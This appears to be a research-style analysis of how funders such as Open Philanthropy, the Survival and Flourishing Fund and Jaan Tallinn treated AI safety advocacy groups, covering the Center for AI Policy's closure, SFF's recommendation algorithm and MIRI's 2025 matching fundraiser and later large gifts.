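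He had sent drafts of his criticisms to all five funders. Several people corrected errors, but he said nobody had answered the main points. One grantmaker warned that complaining in public could make it harder to recruit the experienced political staff he wanted. Open Philanthropy had hired one such person in April 2025, shortly after it decided against funding CAIP.

### Was the problem CAIP itself?

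A commenter on the appeal warned readers about adverse selection. When every major funder has passed on a well-known group, there is often a good reason that outsiders can't see, because funders have private information and little incentive to publish criticism. Green-Lowe replied that he would probably have accepted a specific criticism, such as the names of people CAIP had offended, but nobody had given him one. Both could be right, since vague rejections, though frustrating for the applicant, are what one would expect from funders who had heard something bad in confidence.

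Another commenter suspected that CAIP lost its funding because Thomas Larsen, its co-founder and first chief executive, had left. Larsen, who was well connected in AI safety, departed in the spring of 2024, less than a year after the launch. According to Green-Lowe, he had found political change harder than he expected, thought there was little time left before superintelligence, and preferred research and writing to CAIP's daily work. If donors had trusted Larsen more than the organization, his exit would explain why they stopped giving within a year or so. Green-Lowe came to think this was one of the most important parts of the explanation, though he blamed funders for reading too much into one person's decision.

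The former employee who described the closure also put some of the blame on CAIP. The employee at first believed that funders broadly opposed advocacy, but several people who knew the funding world said the main cause was CAIP's own shortcomings. They said it had hired too quickly, put some people in roles that didn't suit them and lacked a clear direction. Nobody told the employee that CAIP had done more harm than good.

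The employee still thought funders were too strict. Few refused to consider advocacy, but many set a very high bar because a clumsy advocate might make AI a partisan issue or use up policymakers' patience. A person familiar with the field guessed that direct advocacy received about 2.5% of AI safety money, or about $20 million of $800 million a year. The employee's own range was 1% to 15%, so the guess is very rough, but even 15% would be a small share.

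### Americans for Responsible Innovation and PauseAI US

In August 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $3 million to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), another 501(c)(4) organization that began as an advocate. The grant would have covered CAIP's minimum budget for almost two years. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* repeats an assessment that ARI had received large grants from Open Philanthropy for both its lobbying and charitable work, and was less short of money as a result. Open Philanthropy evidently had no rule against funding advocacy or 501(c)(4) organizations.

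However, ARI worked on present-day harms from AI as well as catastrophic risks, and it had a larger team than CAIP, with more conventional policy experience and its own researchers. Green-Lowe wrote that ARI specialized in moderate measures, such as more money for the government institute that writes voluntary AI standards, while CAIP wanted mandatory rules. A funder might have preferred ARI for any of these reasons, and it's unclear from the grant which one mattered.

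PauseAI US asked for much more than either. It wanted a global treaty banning the development of human-level and superhuman AI until people know how to make it safe, a position close to MIRI's. It had at least 15 local groups, whose members contacted their representatives, and had held more than 100 meetings with policymakers. SFF has funded PauseAI, according to a commenter on CAIP's closure, and in 2025 PauseAI US was still looking for money. Some individual donors favoured this kind of work. In *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), a review of the options, one donor put policy work ahead of alignment research and was most optimistic about advocacy for regulation to pause or slow AI.

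CAIP closed while PauseAI US kept going, even though CAIP's demands were more moderate, which suggests that moderate demands were not enough to win over funders. This may be partly because CAIP cost more to run. It depended on a salaried team in Washington that Green-Lowe saw no good way to shrink, whereas PauseAI US could get part of its work from local volunteers. The groups also differed in leadership, tone and reputation, and three cases are far too few to separate the effects of these differences.

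Still, CAIP's failure makes it less likely that MIRI's research past put funders off. Open Philanthropy turned CAIP down over its political skill and lobbying record, and MIRI had even less of a record. Open Philanthropy could have refused to pay for MIRI's policy work on the same grounds, regardless of MIRI's past work in mathematics. The special bar for 501(c)(4) groups would not have applied, because MIRI was a charity.

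## How did the Survival and Flourishing Fund support groups that turned to advocacy?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks several outsiders to judge the same applications, and each influences part of the money, whereas a group seeking a grant from Open Philanthropy had to persuade both the staff and a donor. In 2025, SFF recommended $1,607,000 for MIRI, which by then was mainly an advocacy group.

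SFF organises the rounds and publishes recommendations, but other bodies pay the grants (SFF, 2026). Jaan Tallinn was the only funder in the 2024 and 2025 rounds.

### How SFF divides the money

Groups apply through an online form, which also counts as a request for a "speculation grant", a quick payment ahead of the main round. Tallinn or an SFF adviser picks the people who decide on these requests. Even a small speculation grant guarantees that SFF's recommenders will consider the application. SFF reports that in past rounds, over 95% of the applications the recommenders evaluated had one.

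The recommenders then read the applications and estimate the value of each additional dollar to each group. This value usually falls as the amount rises, since the first $100,000 might keep a team employed while the fifth might pay for something it could do without. As SFF (2023) described in announcing that year's second round, an algorithm uses these estimates to allocate money in turns, with each recommender's money going wherever that person thinks the next dollar would do the most good. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates until the last meeting. Meanwhile, Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender.

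Here is an invented example. Two recommenders, Ana and Ben, have $200,000 each to divide between a campaign group and a research group, in steps of $100,000. They score each step by how much good they think it would do:

| Money to the group | Ana: campaign | Ana: research | Ben: campaign | Ben: research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $100,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Second $100,000 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
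| Third $100,000 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Fourth $100,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |

Ana first gives $100,000 to the campaign group, because that is worth 8 to her and giving it to the research group is worth 5. Ben gives $100,000 to the research group. On Ana's second turn, another $100,000 is worth 6 to her at the campaign group and 4 at the research group, so she chooses the campaign group again, and Ben again chooses the research group. Each group ends up with $200,000, although Ben thinks the campaign is worthless.

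If a committee averaged the scores instead, all $400,000 would go to the research group, because its four steps would average 7, 6, 5 and 4.5, while the campaign group's first $100,000 would average 4.

SFF's real process also includes some averaging. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a simulated extra recommender that used the average of everyone's scores and recommended nothing for MIRI. This doesn't prove that the average recommender thought little of MIRI, because the others may already have given it as much as the average scores could justify. But three recommenders accounted for 97% of MIRI's money, so it plainly did not depend on broad agreement.

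Tallinn can override all of this. SFF notes in *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* that funders always have the final say, and he sometimes makes grants without waiting for the process. In 2023 he gave $1 million to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology before that year's second round had finished. The round would have given it $223,000.

### Why one enthusiastic recommender can be enough

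SFF intends the process to favour projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over projects that everybody likes. This suits advocacy, because people who agree about the danger from AI can still disagree about whether a public campaign will help. At a foundation with one chain of approval, anyone in the chain can stop a grant. An SFF recommender who dislikes a group can argue against it and give it nothing, but can't easily stop a colleague from supporting it.

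SFF also helps recommenders avoid blame for a colleague's choice. They can stay anonymous, and can publicly "disendorse" a grant, which SFF marks with an asterisk. Only three recommendations in the 2024 and 2025 lists have asterisks, and none of them went to the advocacy groups discussed here.

Tallinn has less protection, because his name appears beside every grant. He also picks the recommenders and has the final say, so he has less distance from the choices than Moskovitz would have had with an independent grantmaker. His willingness to accept this exposure probably matters as much as the algorithm, since a donor with Moskovitz's worries could run the same process and then reject the awkward grants.

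Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes mostly about AI, has been a recommender three times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025), he recalls that he struggled to find worthy applications in 2021 but found plenty in 2024 and even more in 2025, when many of the groups were growing beyond what the recommenders could support.

His priorities were quite different from Open Philanthropy's. He saw the most value in groups that influence the AI policies of governments and companies in the right ways, and also valued unconventional technical research of the kind MIRI used to do. Open Philanthropy had put much of its AI money into developing talent, but he gave this low priority, partly because he expected other recommenders to cover it. Having several recommenders allows them to specialise in this way.

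Mowshowitz also warns that recommenders have very little time. In both 2024 and 2025 he worked well beyond the required hours, but still couldn't investigate all the promising applications seriously and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. He advises anyone giving a large sum to do their own research. The lack of time matters more because one recommender's enthusiasm can be enough to get a group funded, and colleagues who are just as busy may not notice if that recommender has misjudged it. Rules of thumb probably also favour well-known groups, and MIRI is one of the best known in the field.

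### What the groups received

The table lists SFF's recommendations for groups that took up advocacy and for three that campaigned from the start. The CAIS Action Fund is CAIS's lobbying affiliate. The 2023 figures include money from Lightspeed Grants, another programme that Tallinn helped finance, because SFF announced the two together. The 2024 figures come from SFF's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025, so all earlier recommendations were for outright grants.

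| Group | Second half of 2023 | 2024 | 2025, grant | 2025, matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | – | $54,000 | $215,000 | $1,392,000 |
| CAIS | $909,000 | $1,146,000 | $434,000 | – |
| CAIS Action Fund | $600,000 | $1,621,000 | $772,000 | – |
| Palisade Research | $566,000 | $586,000 | $205,000 | $928,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | – | $288,000 | – | – |
| PauseAI | $20,000 | – | – | – |
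| ControlAI | – | – | – | – |

A dash means SFF listed nothing under the group's name. The table leaves out money that passed through MIRI to other projects, such as half of a $593,000 recommendation in 2025 for a separate research programme.

These figures don't suggest that SFF punished groups for turning to advocacy. CAIS and its lobbying affiliate, the Action Fund, together received $2.8 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for lobbying groups, but SFF recommended more for the Action Fund than for the CAIS charity in both 2024 and 2025. SFF also supported groups that had never done alignment research, such as the AI Policy Institute, which received $1,635,000 in 2025, slightly more than MIRI.

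MIRI's recommendation grew about thirtyfold between 2024 and 2025, partly because the total for SFF's round rose from $19.9 million to $34.9 million. But most of the increase came from the "Freedom Track", a three-person panel that SFF had set up to look for ways of using AI to strengthen freedom and avoid concentrations of power. The panel recommended $3.3 million in 2024 and $14 million in 2025, and MIRI's share rose from under 2% to about 11%. If its share had stayed the same, MIRI would have received only about $230,000 from the panel in 2025.

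The panel's name probably explains little about its choice of MIRI, because recommenders in 2025 often supported applications outside their own tracks. At least two of its three members, Mowshowitz and Nell Watson, had also been on it in 2024, so a complete change of members can't explain the increase either. A more likely explanation is MIRI's need for money. At the end of 2024 it expected to have $16 million in reserves, so even a recommender who admired its work would have expected another $100,000 to make little difference. A year later it expected to have $10 million and wanted to hire. This is only a guess, since neither Mowshowitz nor Watson has said how they scored MIRI.

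Two MIRI leaders, Bourgon and Soares, were among the six Main Track recommenders in 2025. SFF named both but did not explain in its announcement how it handled the conflict of interest. Their track recommended only $46,000 of MIRI's funding, so most of it can't have come directly from them. They could still have influenced the other recommenders, because recommenders discuss applications before deciding on amounts.

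ControlAI isn't listed in any of the three rounds, but SFF doesn't publish the names of groups it turns down, so we can't tell whether ControlAI applied.

SFF planned to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. It expected to announce the main recommendations in September, but doesn't appear to have published them by early October.

### MIRI's $1.6 million matching pledge

A matching pledge is money that a funder pays only as the recipient raises money elsewhere. MIRI chose a one-to-one rate and a deadline of December 31, 2025, so Tallinn would give a dollar for each dollar that other donors gave by then, up to the pledge's limit. Other groups chose different rates, such as FAR.AI's 25 cents per dollar, which meant it would have to raise almost $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000. MIRI's pledge was the largest of the 29 that SFF announced.

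MIRI told donors that the whole $1.6 million from SFF depended on their gifts, although SFF listed $215,000 of it as a speculation grant. Both descriptions could be right, because SFF's totals include $880,000 in speculation grants that still depended on matching, and MIRI's grant was probably one of them.

Groups have a good reason to ask for a matching grant, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) algorithm favours those that do. SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* describes the method. The algorithm first calculates what each group would receive without matching and how valuable the recommenders think that money would be. It then adds the value of the outside money that the group is expected to raise to claim the match. Dividing this total by the value without matching gives a multiplier, which raises the recommenders' scores before the algorithm allocates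 the money again.

Suppose the campaign group in the invented example asks for all of its money as a one-to-one match. Ana thinks its first $200,000 is worth 8 + 6 = 14. If the group claims the full match, outside donors add another $200,000, worth 2 + 1 = 3. The multiplier is 17/14, or about 1.2. If she had scored the third and fourth steps at 5 each, the multiplier would be 24/14, or about 1.7. The method therefore helps most when a group still has good uses for more money. MIRI planned to hire, so asking for a match may have increased its recommendation.

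### Did the match add any money?

MIRI had to raise money from other donors to receive Tallinn's. It raised just over $1.8 million, enough to get all of it. If donors had given only $1 million, SFF's rules would have reduced Tallinn's payment by about $600,000.

The match did not necessarily double each donor's gift, because donors gave about $200,000 more than it required. MIRI would still have received all of Tallinn's money if any one person who gave less than that surplus had given nothing. Donors couldn't have known this, and someone who gave early, when it was unclear whether MIRI would reach $1.6 million, had a reasonable chance of bringing in extra money.

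SFF can also match donations that the match didn't cause. It counts gifts that donors had promised before it announced the pledge, as long as the money arrived afterwards, and gifts from people who had never heard of the match. A group can choose to exclude a regular donor so that it has to find new ones. The algorithm probably gives matches too much credit, because it counts the outside money needed to claim them as a benefit, even though some of that money would have come anyway.

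SFF's rules cover how to pay a partial match but not what happens to money a group fails to claim. They neither require Tallinn to give the remainder to another group nor prevent him from doing so. He gives to AI safety every year, so much of any unclaimed money would probably go to similar groups eventually. If so, MIRI's donors mostly affected how much of his giving went to MIRI, rather than how much he gave altogether. This reading fits one of SFF's stated goals, which is to defer partly to other donors on how much a group should receive.

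The match could still have increased total giving if it persuaded people to donate money they would otherwise have spent on themselves. But without it, some of MIRI's supporters would presumably have given to other groups working on AI risk. MIRI could have kept an ordinary grant whatever other donors did, so the pledge was better for MIRI only if it attracted extra donations or if the algorithm made it larger than the grant would have been. Both are plausible, but nobody has published evidence of how much either contributed.

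### Tallinn's reasons, and the risk of relying on him

*Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* (Tallinn, 2025) describes what appears to be the matching programme as an experiment to help applicants raise money more widely, because SFF's funds were getting "ridiculously contested". It reports that Tallinn's donations funded $51 million in grants in 2024. It doesn't explain why he supports advocacy, and the SFF process means he doesn't have to defend each choice himself.

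Jaan Tallinn's other giving suggests that he is sympathetic to advocacy. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) notes that he helped found and fund the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. His uncertainty may be another reason to let several people decide. When a reader asked about his plans, Tallinn replied that he was quite unsure how soon advanced AI would arrive, and that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it wouldn't be obvious what to spend it on.

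Twelve recommenders give groups several chances to find a supporter, but the money still comes from one man, Tallinn. His formal commitment to give each year ended with 2024. It set his minimum for that year at 20,000 times the lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency, which came to $42 million. A fall in the price would have reduced what he had to give. For 2025 he had pledged at least $10 million to the SFF round, which recommended $34 million. Groups that relied on the pledged minimum would have planned for less than a third of what he eventually agreed to fund.

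Support for individual groups has swung more sharply than the total. In 2025, MIRI's recommendation rose, while the combined amount for CAIS and its Action Fund fell by more than half, to $1.2 million. SFF changes some of its recommenders each year and gives no feedback to groups it turns down, so a group that loses support may never find out why. Rounds also take six to eight months. The Center for AI Policy ran out of money in June 2025, about three months before SFF was due to announce that year's recommendations.

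SFF is trying to reduce this dependence. Besides the matching pledges, it tried to connect groups with other donors by publishing *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), a list of recommendations beyond what Tallinn was funding. But SFF couldn't replace a funder the size of Coefficient Giving. It organised $35 million in gifts and grants in 2025, according to a copy of its homepage on Longterm Wiki, about a tenth of the $351 million in commitments that Coefficient Giving reported for that year. MIRI's $1.6 million was the third-largest recommendation in SFF's 2025 round, but it would have covered less than three months of the $8 million budget MIRI was planning for 2026.

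## What happened when MIRI asked the public for money?

MIRI tries to keep at least two years' spending in reserve. Early in 2024, it had expected to fall below that level by December, but it still had about $16 million, so it invited gifts informally instead of holding an appeal. In its research years, it had much less in reserve relative to its spending, and it entered 2020 with enough for only 1.2 to 1.4 years after its previous appeal, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020).

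The invitation seems to have brought in little. A year later, MIRI expected to have spent $7.1 million in 2025 and to end the year with $10 million. If that and the earlier $16 million estimate were both about right, only about $1.1 million came in during 2025, and some of it was presumably investment income. On those figures, MIRI's reserves were shrinking by about $6 million a year when it launched its first appeal in six years, in December 2025.

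### Why MIRI asked for $6 million

MIRI based its target on the two-year rule. Its median projection for its 2026 budget was $8 million, so covering two years of spending would take $16 million, $6 million more than it had. SFF's matching pledge would supply $1.6 million of this, leaving $4.4 million for donors to give. MIRI told supporters in a newsletter that it had enough money for 15 months and that a successful appeal would extend this to 24.

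MIRI also set a stretch target of $10 million. That would have brought its reserves to $20 million, enough for two years of spending at $10 million a year, near the top of its projections.

MIRI could have paid for everything in its 2026 budget without the appeal, but it wanted the confidence to hire people and start long projects. Its communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. MIRI didn't know whether it would add one or two people or many more, and said this depended partly on money. The $8 million already included $0.6 million to $1 million for new staff.

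The budget put $3.2 million into outreach, $2.6 million into operations and $2.3 million into research. (These add up to $8.1 million because of rounding.) About $2 million of the outreach money was for staff and $1.2 million for programmes, while nearly all the research money was for staff. The research was mostly the governance team's work on questions such as how countries could enforce a halt to AI development. MIRI still supported some technical alignment research, but a donor who wanted to fund that older kind of work would have found little of it in this budget.

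MIRI's main evidence that the new strategy was working was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that came out in September 2025 and became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI said that members of Congress had told it the book affected their thinking, but it acknowledged that this might not lead to action. MIRI had spent far more on producing and promoting the book than the book had earned, and it didn't expect sales to become a net source of income.

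### A slow month and a very good last week

Donations came in slowly at first. Probably about a week before the deadline, Mueller (2025) noted on LessWrong that MIRI's public counter had reached only $547,024. Half of that was matching money, so donors had given about $273,000. Someone in the discussion called the situation "borderline catastrophic" and projected that donations would reach $368,000 by December 31, in which case MIRI would lose more than $1.2 million of the match.

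People in the discussion wondered why MIRI wasn't promoting the appeal more. One suggested that MIRI might have funders ready to step in if the appeal failed, but said this was pure speculation. A part-time SFF worker said that any matching money MIRI failed to claim would go back to Tallinn. The worker guessed that SFF would have given MIRI somewhat less if it had asked for an ordinary grant, and that a poor public response would make SFF less keen to support MIRI in future.

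The counter had probably understated donations. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that donors gave $514,853 before December 25, almost twice what the counter had implied. Some of the difference could have arrived in the day or two after Mueller's post. But MIRI also added about $200,000 to its total after its first count in January, which came to just over $1.6 million. The additions included cheques posted before the deadline, employers' matching gifts and payments from donor-advised funds, which are accounts that donors pay into and later direct to charities.

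From December 25 on, donors gave $1,287,584, or 71% of the total, including $582,427 on December 31 alone. By its final count, MIRI began that day about $380,000 short of the donations it needed to claim the full match. December 31 was both the matching deadline and the end of the US tax year, so we can't tell how much of the rush was due to the match. Many people who give to charity in December would have given then anyway.

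Donors gave $1,802,437, and the match brought the total to $3,402,437, or 57% of the $6 million target. (MIRI's recap also gives the total as $3,409,437, but its figures add up to the lower number.) The 57% overstates the public's response, because SFF had already promised the matching money when MIRI set the target. Donors gave 41% of the $4.4 million that MIRI had asked them for. The appeal increased MIRI's expected reserves from 15 months' spending to about 20.

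### Was it MIRI's best appeal?

MIRI called it its largest fundraiser ever, which is true only if the matching funds are included. The table compares it with MIRI's last three fundraisers for research. The earlier figures come from MIRI (2018), MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) and the 2019 review. For 2017 and 2018, the table gives the highest of MIRI's targets.

| Appeal | Total | Matching money | Total without it | Donors | Target |
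|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | $300,000 | $2.2 million | 358 | $1.25 million |
| 2018 | $951,817 | about $350,000 | about $600,000 | 348 | $1.2 million |
| 2019 | $601,120 | about $46,000 | about $555,000 | over 259 | $1 million |
| 2025 | $3,402,437 | $1,600,000 | $1.8 million | about 350 | $6 million |

Donors gave roughly three times as much in 2025 as in 2018 or 2019, but about 18% less than in 2017. The comparison slightly understates 2018 donations because that year's matching figure includes employers' contributions, which MIRI counted as donations in 2025.

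MIRI's 2017 appeal depended heavily on a few donors. Vitalik Buterin gave $763,970 in ether near the end, and another donor gave $367,575. Without Buterin's gift and the match, MIRI would have raised about $1.4 million, less than donors gave in 2025. In its 2019 review, MIRI said that one to four large donors usually affected its total strongly, and that many of them gave only once or irregularly.

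Cryptocurrency made an even bigger difference. It made up 66% of the 2017 total and about 6% of the 2018 total, after prices had fallen sharply. Those percentages imply that MIRI raised about $850,000 in ordinary money in 2017 and about $895,000 in 2018, including matches. The drop of more than $1.5 million between the two appeals therefore came entirely from cryptocurrency giving. MIRI had the same research strategy in both years.

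In its 2025 recap, MIRI noted that cryptocurrency markets were down for much of the last quarter, which may have reduced donations. It didn't say how much of the money was in cryptocurrency. But if the weak market did reduce donations, support for MIRI was stronger than $1.8 million suggests. The fairer comparison is probably with 2018 and 2019, when prices were also low, and the 2025 appeal did much better than the appeals in those years.

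It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from the new strategy. By 2025, far more people had heard about the danger from AI, and MIRI had a bestselling book and could offer a much larger donation match. Regular supporters had also gone six years without an appeal, so some may have given more than usual. MIRI's turn to advocacy might even have put off some donors, with these other changes more than making up for the loss.

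Donors weren't especially enthusiastic about MIRI's research either by the time it last asked them to fund it, in 2019. That appeal reached only 60% of its target. MIRI suspected that some supporters thought extra money would do less good now that its budget had grown, and that others who used to earn money to give away had taken jobs working on the problems themselves. Another possible reason it listed was its policy of keeping research private by default. Several donors had said that they disagreed with the policy or couldn't judge MIRI's work without seeing more of it. The later turn to advocacy gave donors more work that they could see.

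### Who gave?

About 155 of MIRI's donors in 2025 had given before, and they provided 62% of the donated money. Another 195 were new and provided the remaining 38%. Returning donors gave about $7,200 on average, and new donors gave about $3,500.

Most donors gave much less than that. MIRI thanked about 50 individuals for gifts of around $5,000 or more, which leaves about 300 smaller donors. In 2017, donors who gave between $500 and $5,000 averaged about $1,500 each. At that average, the 300 smaller donors in 2025 would have given about $450,000, and the other 50 would have given the remaining $1.35 million, or about $27,000 each. This estimate is rough, but many of the small gifts were probably below $500, so the 50 larger donors may well have provided more than three-quarters of the money. When MIRI said the whole $1.8 million came from "small donors", it presumably meant small compared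 with foundations and billionaires.

Most donors were new, but the total number was almost the same as in 2017 and 2018. I would have expected more after a bestseller and interviews with millions of views. MIRI counts all anonymous donors as one person, so the real number is higher, though probably not by enough to suggest that its much larger audience had become a large base of donors. People worried by the book can respond in ways other than giving money to MIRI, and many may not have known that it was raising money.

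These numbers only partly show how many of MIRI's research funders would support the new work, as MIRI had asked in 2024. Some clearly did, since at least three people MIRI had thanked by name for gifts in 2019 were among its larger donors in 2025. But MIRI lists two of its biggest individual donors from the 2017 appeal as past contributors, meaning it had recorded less than $500 from each in the five years to April 2026. They might have objected to advocacy, but there are other possible explanations, since both had given cryptocurrency in 2017 and MIRI had not held an appeal for most of those five years.

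MIRI hasn't said how many of the 155 returning donors first gave during its research years. It had 4,872 contributors over its history, so the great majority of past donors didn't give in 2025. But many of them must have stopped giving long before MIRI changed its strategy, so the low return rate is little evidence of how they felt about the change.

### What critics on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted to know

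MIRI also posted the appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers want to compare charities by their results. Some were unconvinced, and Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered several of them but said he couldn't speak for MIRI's leaders.

One reader wanted a concrete list of MIRI's outputs and budgets for the last several years. The reader said MIRI could describe what kind of work its secret projects involved, how many hours they took and whether anything came of them, without revealing anything dangerous. Keeping this private might be acceptable when asking a few wealthy donors, but it seemed to the reader a poor way to raise a large sum from the public.

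Sabien replied that people made slightly too much of MIRI's secrecy, and that it wasn't why MIRI published no full list. MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one. He thought people who wanted to buy "a specific known product" should give MIRI less of their money. He said MIRI had posted on the forum mainly for the few readers who liked its approach anyway, and because the two communities had a long shared history.

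The reader did not think this excused MIRI from the usual questions, since other charities whose projects change a lot still have to explain what worked, how they know and what it cost. Sabien then gave his personal view of MIRI's record. He considered its theoretical research on agents and its book clear successes. He thought the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. He said projects did better when somebody with a clear vision was in charge, and that MIRI's estimates of its chances seemed fairly accurate. But he couldn't offer much to help an outsider judge future projects, because MIRI meant to try things it had never done. The book was the one partial guide, since it had also been new to MIRI.

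This was a frank answer, but it gave a skeptical donor very little to check. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had mostly been unimpressed by the theoretical work they saw in 2016, so a donor had some reason to want more than an employee's opinion of it. The book's sales are easier to verify, but they don't show whether it made a halt to AI development any more likely. MIRI had been open about its budget and how it would divide the money, but it didn't give donors a way to connect past spending with results. Donors who cared about that had much the same complaint as in 2019, even though MIRI was now doing far more of its work in public.

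A harsher critic questioned Yudkowsky's judgement, arguing that he had worked out his theory of AI danger before deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, came to dominate the field. Yudkowsky had expected other methods to lead to human-level AI, and his conclusions hardly changed when that expectation turned out to be wrong. The critic asked why, since a complete change in how AI systems work should have affected any argument that depended on how they work.

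Sabien thought the argument had never depended on a particular method. Yudkowsky believed that any system capable enough to transform the world would be extremely hard to make safe, and that deep learning made this worse because people understand deep learning systems less well than ones they design by hand. Sabien compared the situation to playing against Stockfish, a very strong chess program that you can be confident will win even though you can't predict its moves.

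Another commenter thought Sabien was defending a weaker claim than the one in MIRI's book. A powerful AI could be very hard to make safe, the commenter argued, without being nearly certain to kill everyone. It might harm people in other ways, or make a deal with them. To rule out these possibilities, MIRI would need to know a lot about how real systems will behave, so its record of predicting AI would matter. Sabien denied that the claims conflicted, and said that MIRI's warnings about deception and hacking by AI systems were coming true.

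Part of the critic's case was weak. It relied on memories of Facebook exchanges from around 2016, and after looking up the old comments in January 2026, the critic warned readers that these memories were unreliable. Another reader had already produced a 2008 post in which Yudkowsky rejected the traditional, hand-coded approach to AI. But it is still fair to ask why the theory survived such a large change in technology. Sabien's answer is coherent, but it makes MIRI's record harder for donors to use. If MIRI's wrong guesses about the route to advanced AI don't count against it, because only the outcome matters, then its correct predictions about today's systems should presumably count for less too.

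The same critic doubted that MIRI's leaders were suited to advocacy. The critic said they were too quick to attack people who disagreed with them, which researchers might get away with but people trying to persuade the public couldn't. Open Philanthropy had similarly worried in 2016 that MIRI's manner put off mainstream researchers. The critic also pointed out that donors could instead use the $6 million to $10 million to help people in extreme poverty or farm animals, or to fund other AI safety groups. The critic thought MIRI deserved close scrutiny because it wanted to influence national and international policy, and Yudkowsky's preferred policy might increase the risk of war.

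Sabien thought it strange that critics of a new and very powerful technology had to prove it was dangerous, when its developers didn't have to prove it was a good idea. That is a reasonable point, but a donor could agree with it and still prefer another group to make the case. The book's reception is better evidence of whether MIRI could make it. According to the appeal, the book's endorsers included a retired three-star general, the economist Ben Bernanke and public figures from across American politics. Journalists were often sharply divided about the book. MIRI's leaders could evidently win over some important people outside their own community, whatever effect their manner had on others.

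I don't think these exchanges can explain why the appeal missed its target. Only a few people took part, and MIRI had not expected most of the forum's readers to be interested. Nobody has surveyed the people who decided not to give. The exchanges do suggest that the donors MIRI could attract were people who already trusted its judgement and didn't need a detailed account of results. This may be one reason returning donors gave about twice as much on average as new ones.

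### No new appeal by autumn 2026

After falling short, MIRI expected to spend much of 2026 raising money. Gifts of $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Moskovitz made this unnecessary. In a June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), MIRI told supporters that the new money would allow "bigger, bolder plans". It asked them to help publicise a documentary about AI and to contact their political representatives, but did not ask for donations.

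MIRI's latest posts in the autumn of 2026 didn't include an appeal either. MIRI was giving away 1,000 electronic copies of its book. This doesn't rule out another appeal that year, since MIRI made all four appeals compared here at or near the end of the year.

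## Which wealthy individuals stepped in?

MIRI's December 2025 appeal ended about $2.6 million short of the $6 million target that MIRI (2025) had set. In January 2026 an anonymous donor approached MIRI and offered $2.9 million to complete it. (This was slightly more than the final gap, probably because MIRI's first count of donations was about $200,000 too low.) Shortly afterwards, Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI announced both gifts in June. With the appeal, they brought its new money to about $16.3 million:

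| Source | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10,000,000 | 61% |
| Anonymous donor | $2,900,000 | 18% |
| About 350 donors to the appeal | $1,802,437 | 11% |
| SFF's matching pledge | $1,600,000 | 10% |

Two donors therefore provided 79% of the money, and neither gave it in response to the matching offer, which had already expired.

MIRI said it had "roughly tripled" its reserves. Before the appeal, it had expected to finish 2025 with $10 million. Adding $16.3 million gives about 2.6 times that amount, before subtracting any spending in early 2026. Reserves would have tripled if MIRI had started from about $8 million. Either way, it had enough for roughly three years at its planned spending of $8 million a year, well above its usual goal of two years.

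### Where the $10 million came from

MIRI credited the gift to Moskovitz himself and didn't mention Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. It has not said whether the money came from his personal fortune, Good Ventures, or a donor-advised fund. Forbes India's *Change agents* put his personal fortune at about $11 billion in late 2025, with roughly another $10 billion in Good Ventures and more in donor-advised funds.

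MIRI evidently didn't record Moskovitz's $10 million gift as another grant from Open Philanthropy, its old institutional funder. MIRI's list of top contributors, last updated on April 30, 2026, credited Open Philanthropy with $15.9 million. The four grants that Open Philanthropy made between 2016 and 2020 already come to about $14.6 million, so that figure can't include another $10 million. Moskovitz had no separate entry either, so the list may just have been out of date.

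If Good Ventures did pay, its tax return should eventually show the grant. A grant from a donor-advised fund would be harder to trace. Observer noted, for example, that one such fund's filings don't show where the money of another technology billionaire, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, ends up.

A personal gift would be compatible with Good Ventures' institutional limits. Nobody at Coefficient Giving would have had to argue for MIRI or put the gift through internal review, and it would not commit either organisation to funding similar groups. The gift is also small by the standards of Moskovitz's giving. Observer reports that Coefficient Giving committed up to $160 million in 2026 to Resolution, a new nonprofit doing technical alignment research, and $160 million is 16 times what MIRI received.

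It is harder to reconcile with what Moskovitz said in 2024. He had objected that the rationality community's habits made room for views he didn't want to be associated with. He wrote that he couldn't control the norms of the wider effective altruism community, but he could control "whether I fuel it". He also told a critic that many of Open Philanthropy's own staff disagreed with him and wanted to keep working with rationalists. So in this case the reluctance had come more from Moskovitz than from the staff, yet he later gave $10 million to the organisation whose founder started LessWrong.

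Giving personally would not have protected Moskovitz from blame either. MIRI named him in its announcement, and he had already concluded that critics would hold him responsible even for the choices of an independent grantmaker. He had been willing to accept such blame for causes he had conviction about, such as the couple's political work. But he has given no public reason for the MIRI gift, and MIRI's announcement doesn't report one. The gift shows that his earlier objections didn't rule out funding MIRI, but not which of them, if any, he has dropped.

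### What he has said about AI

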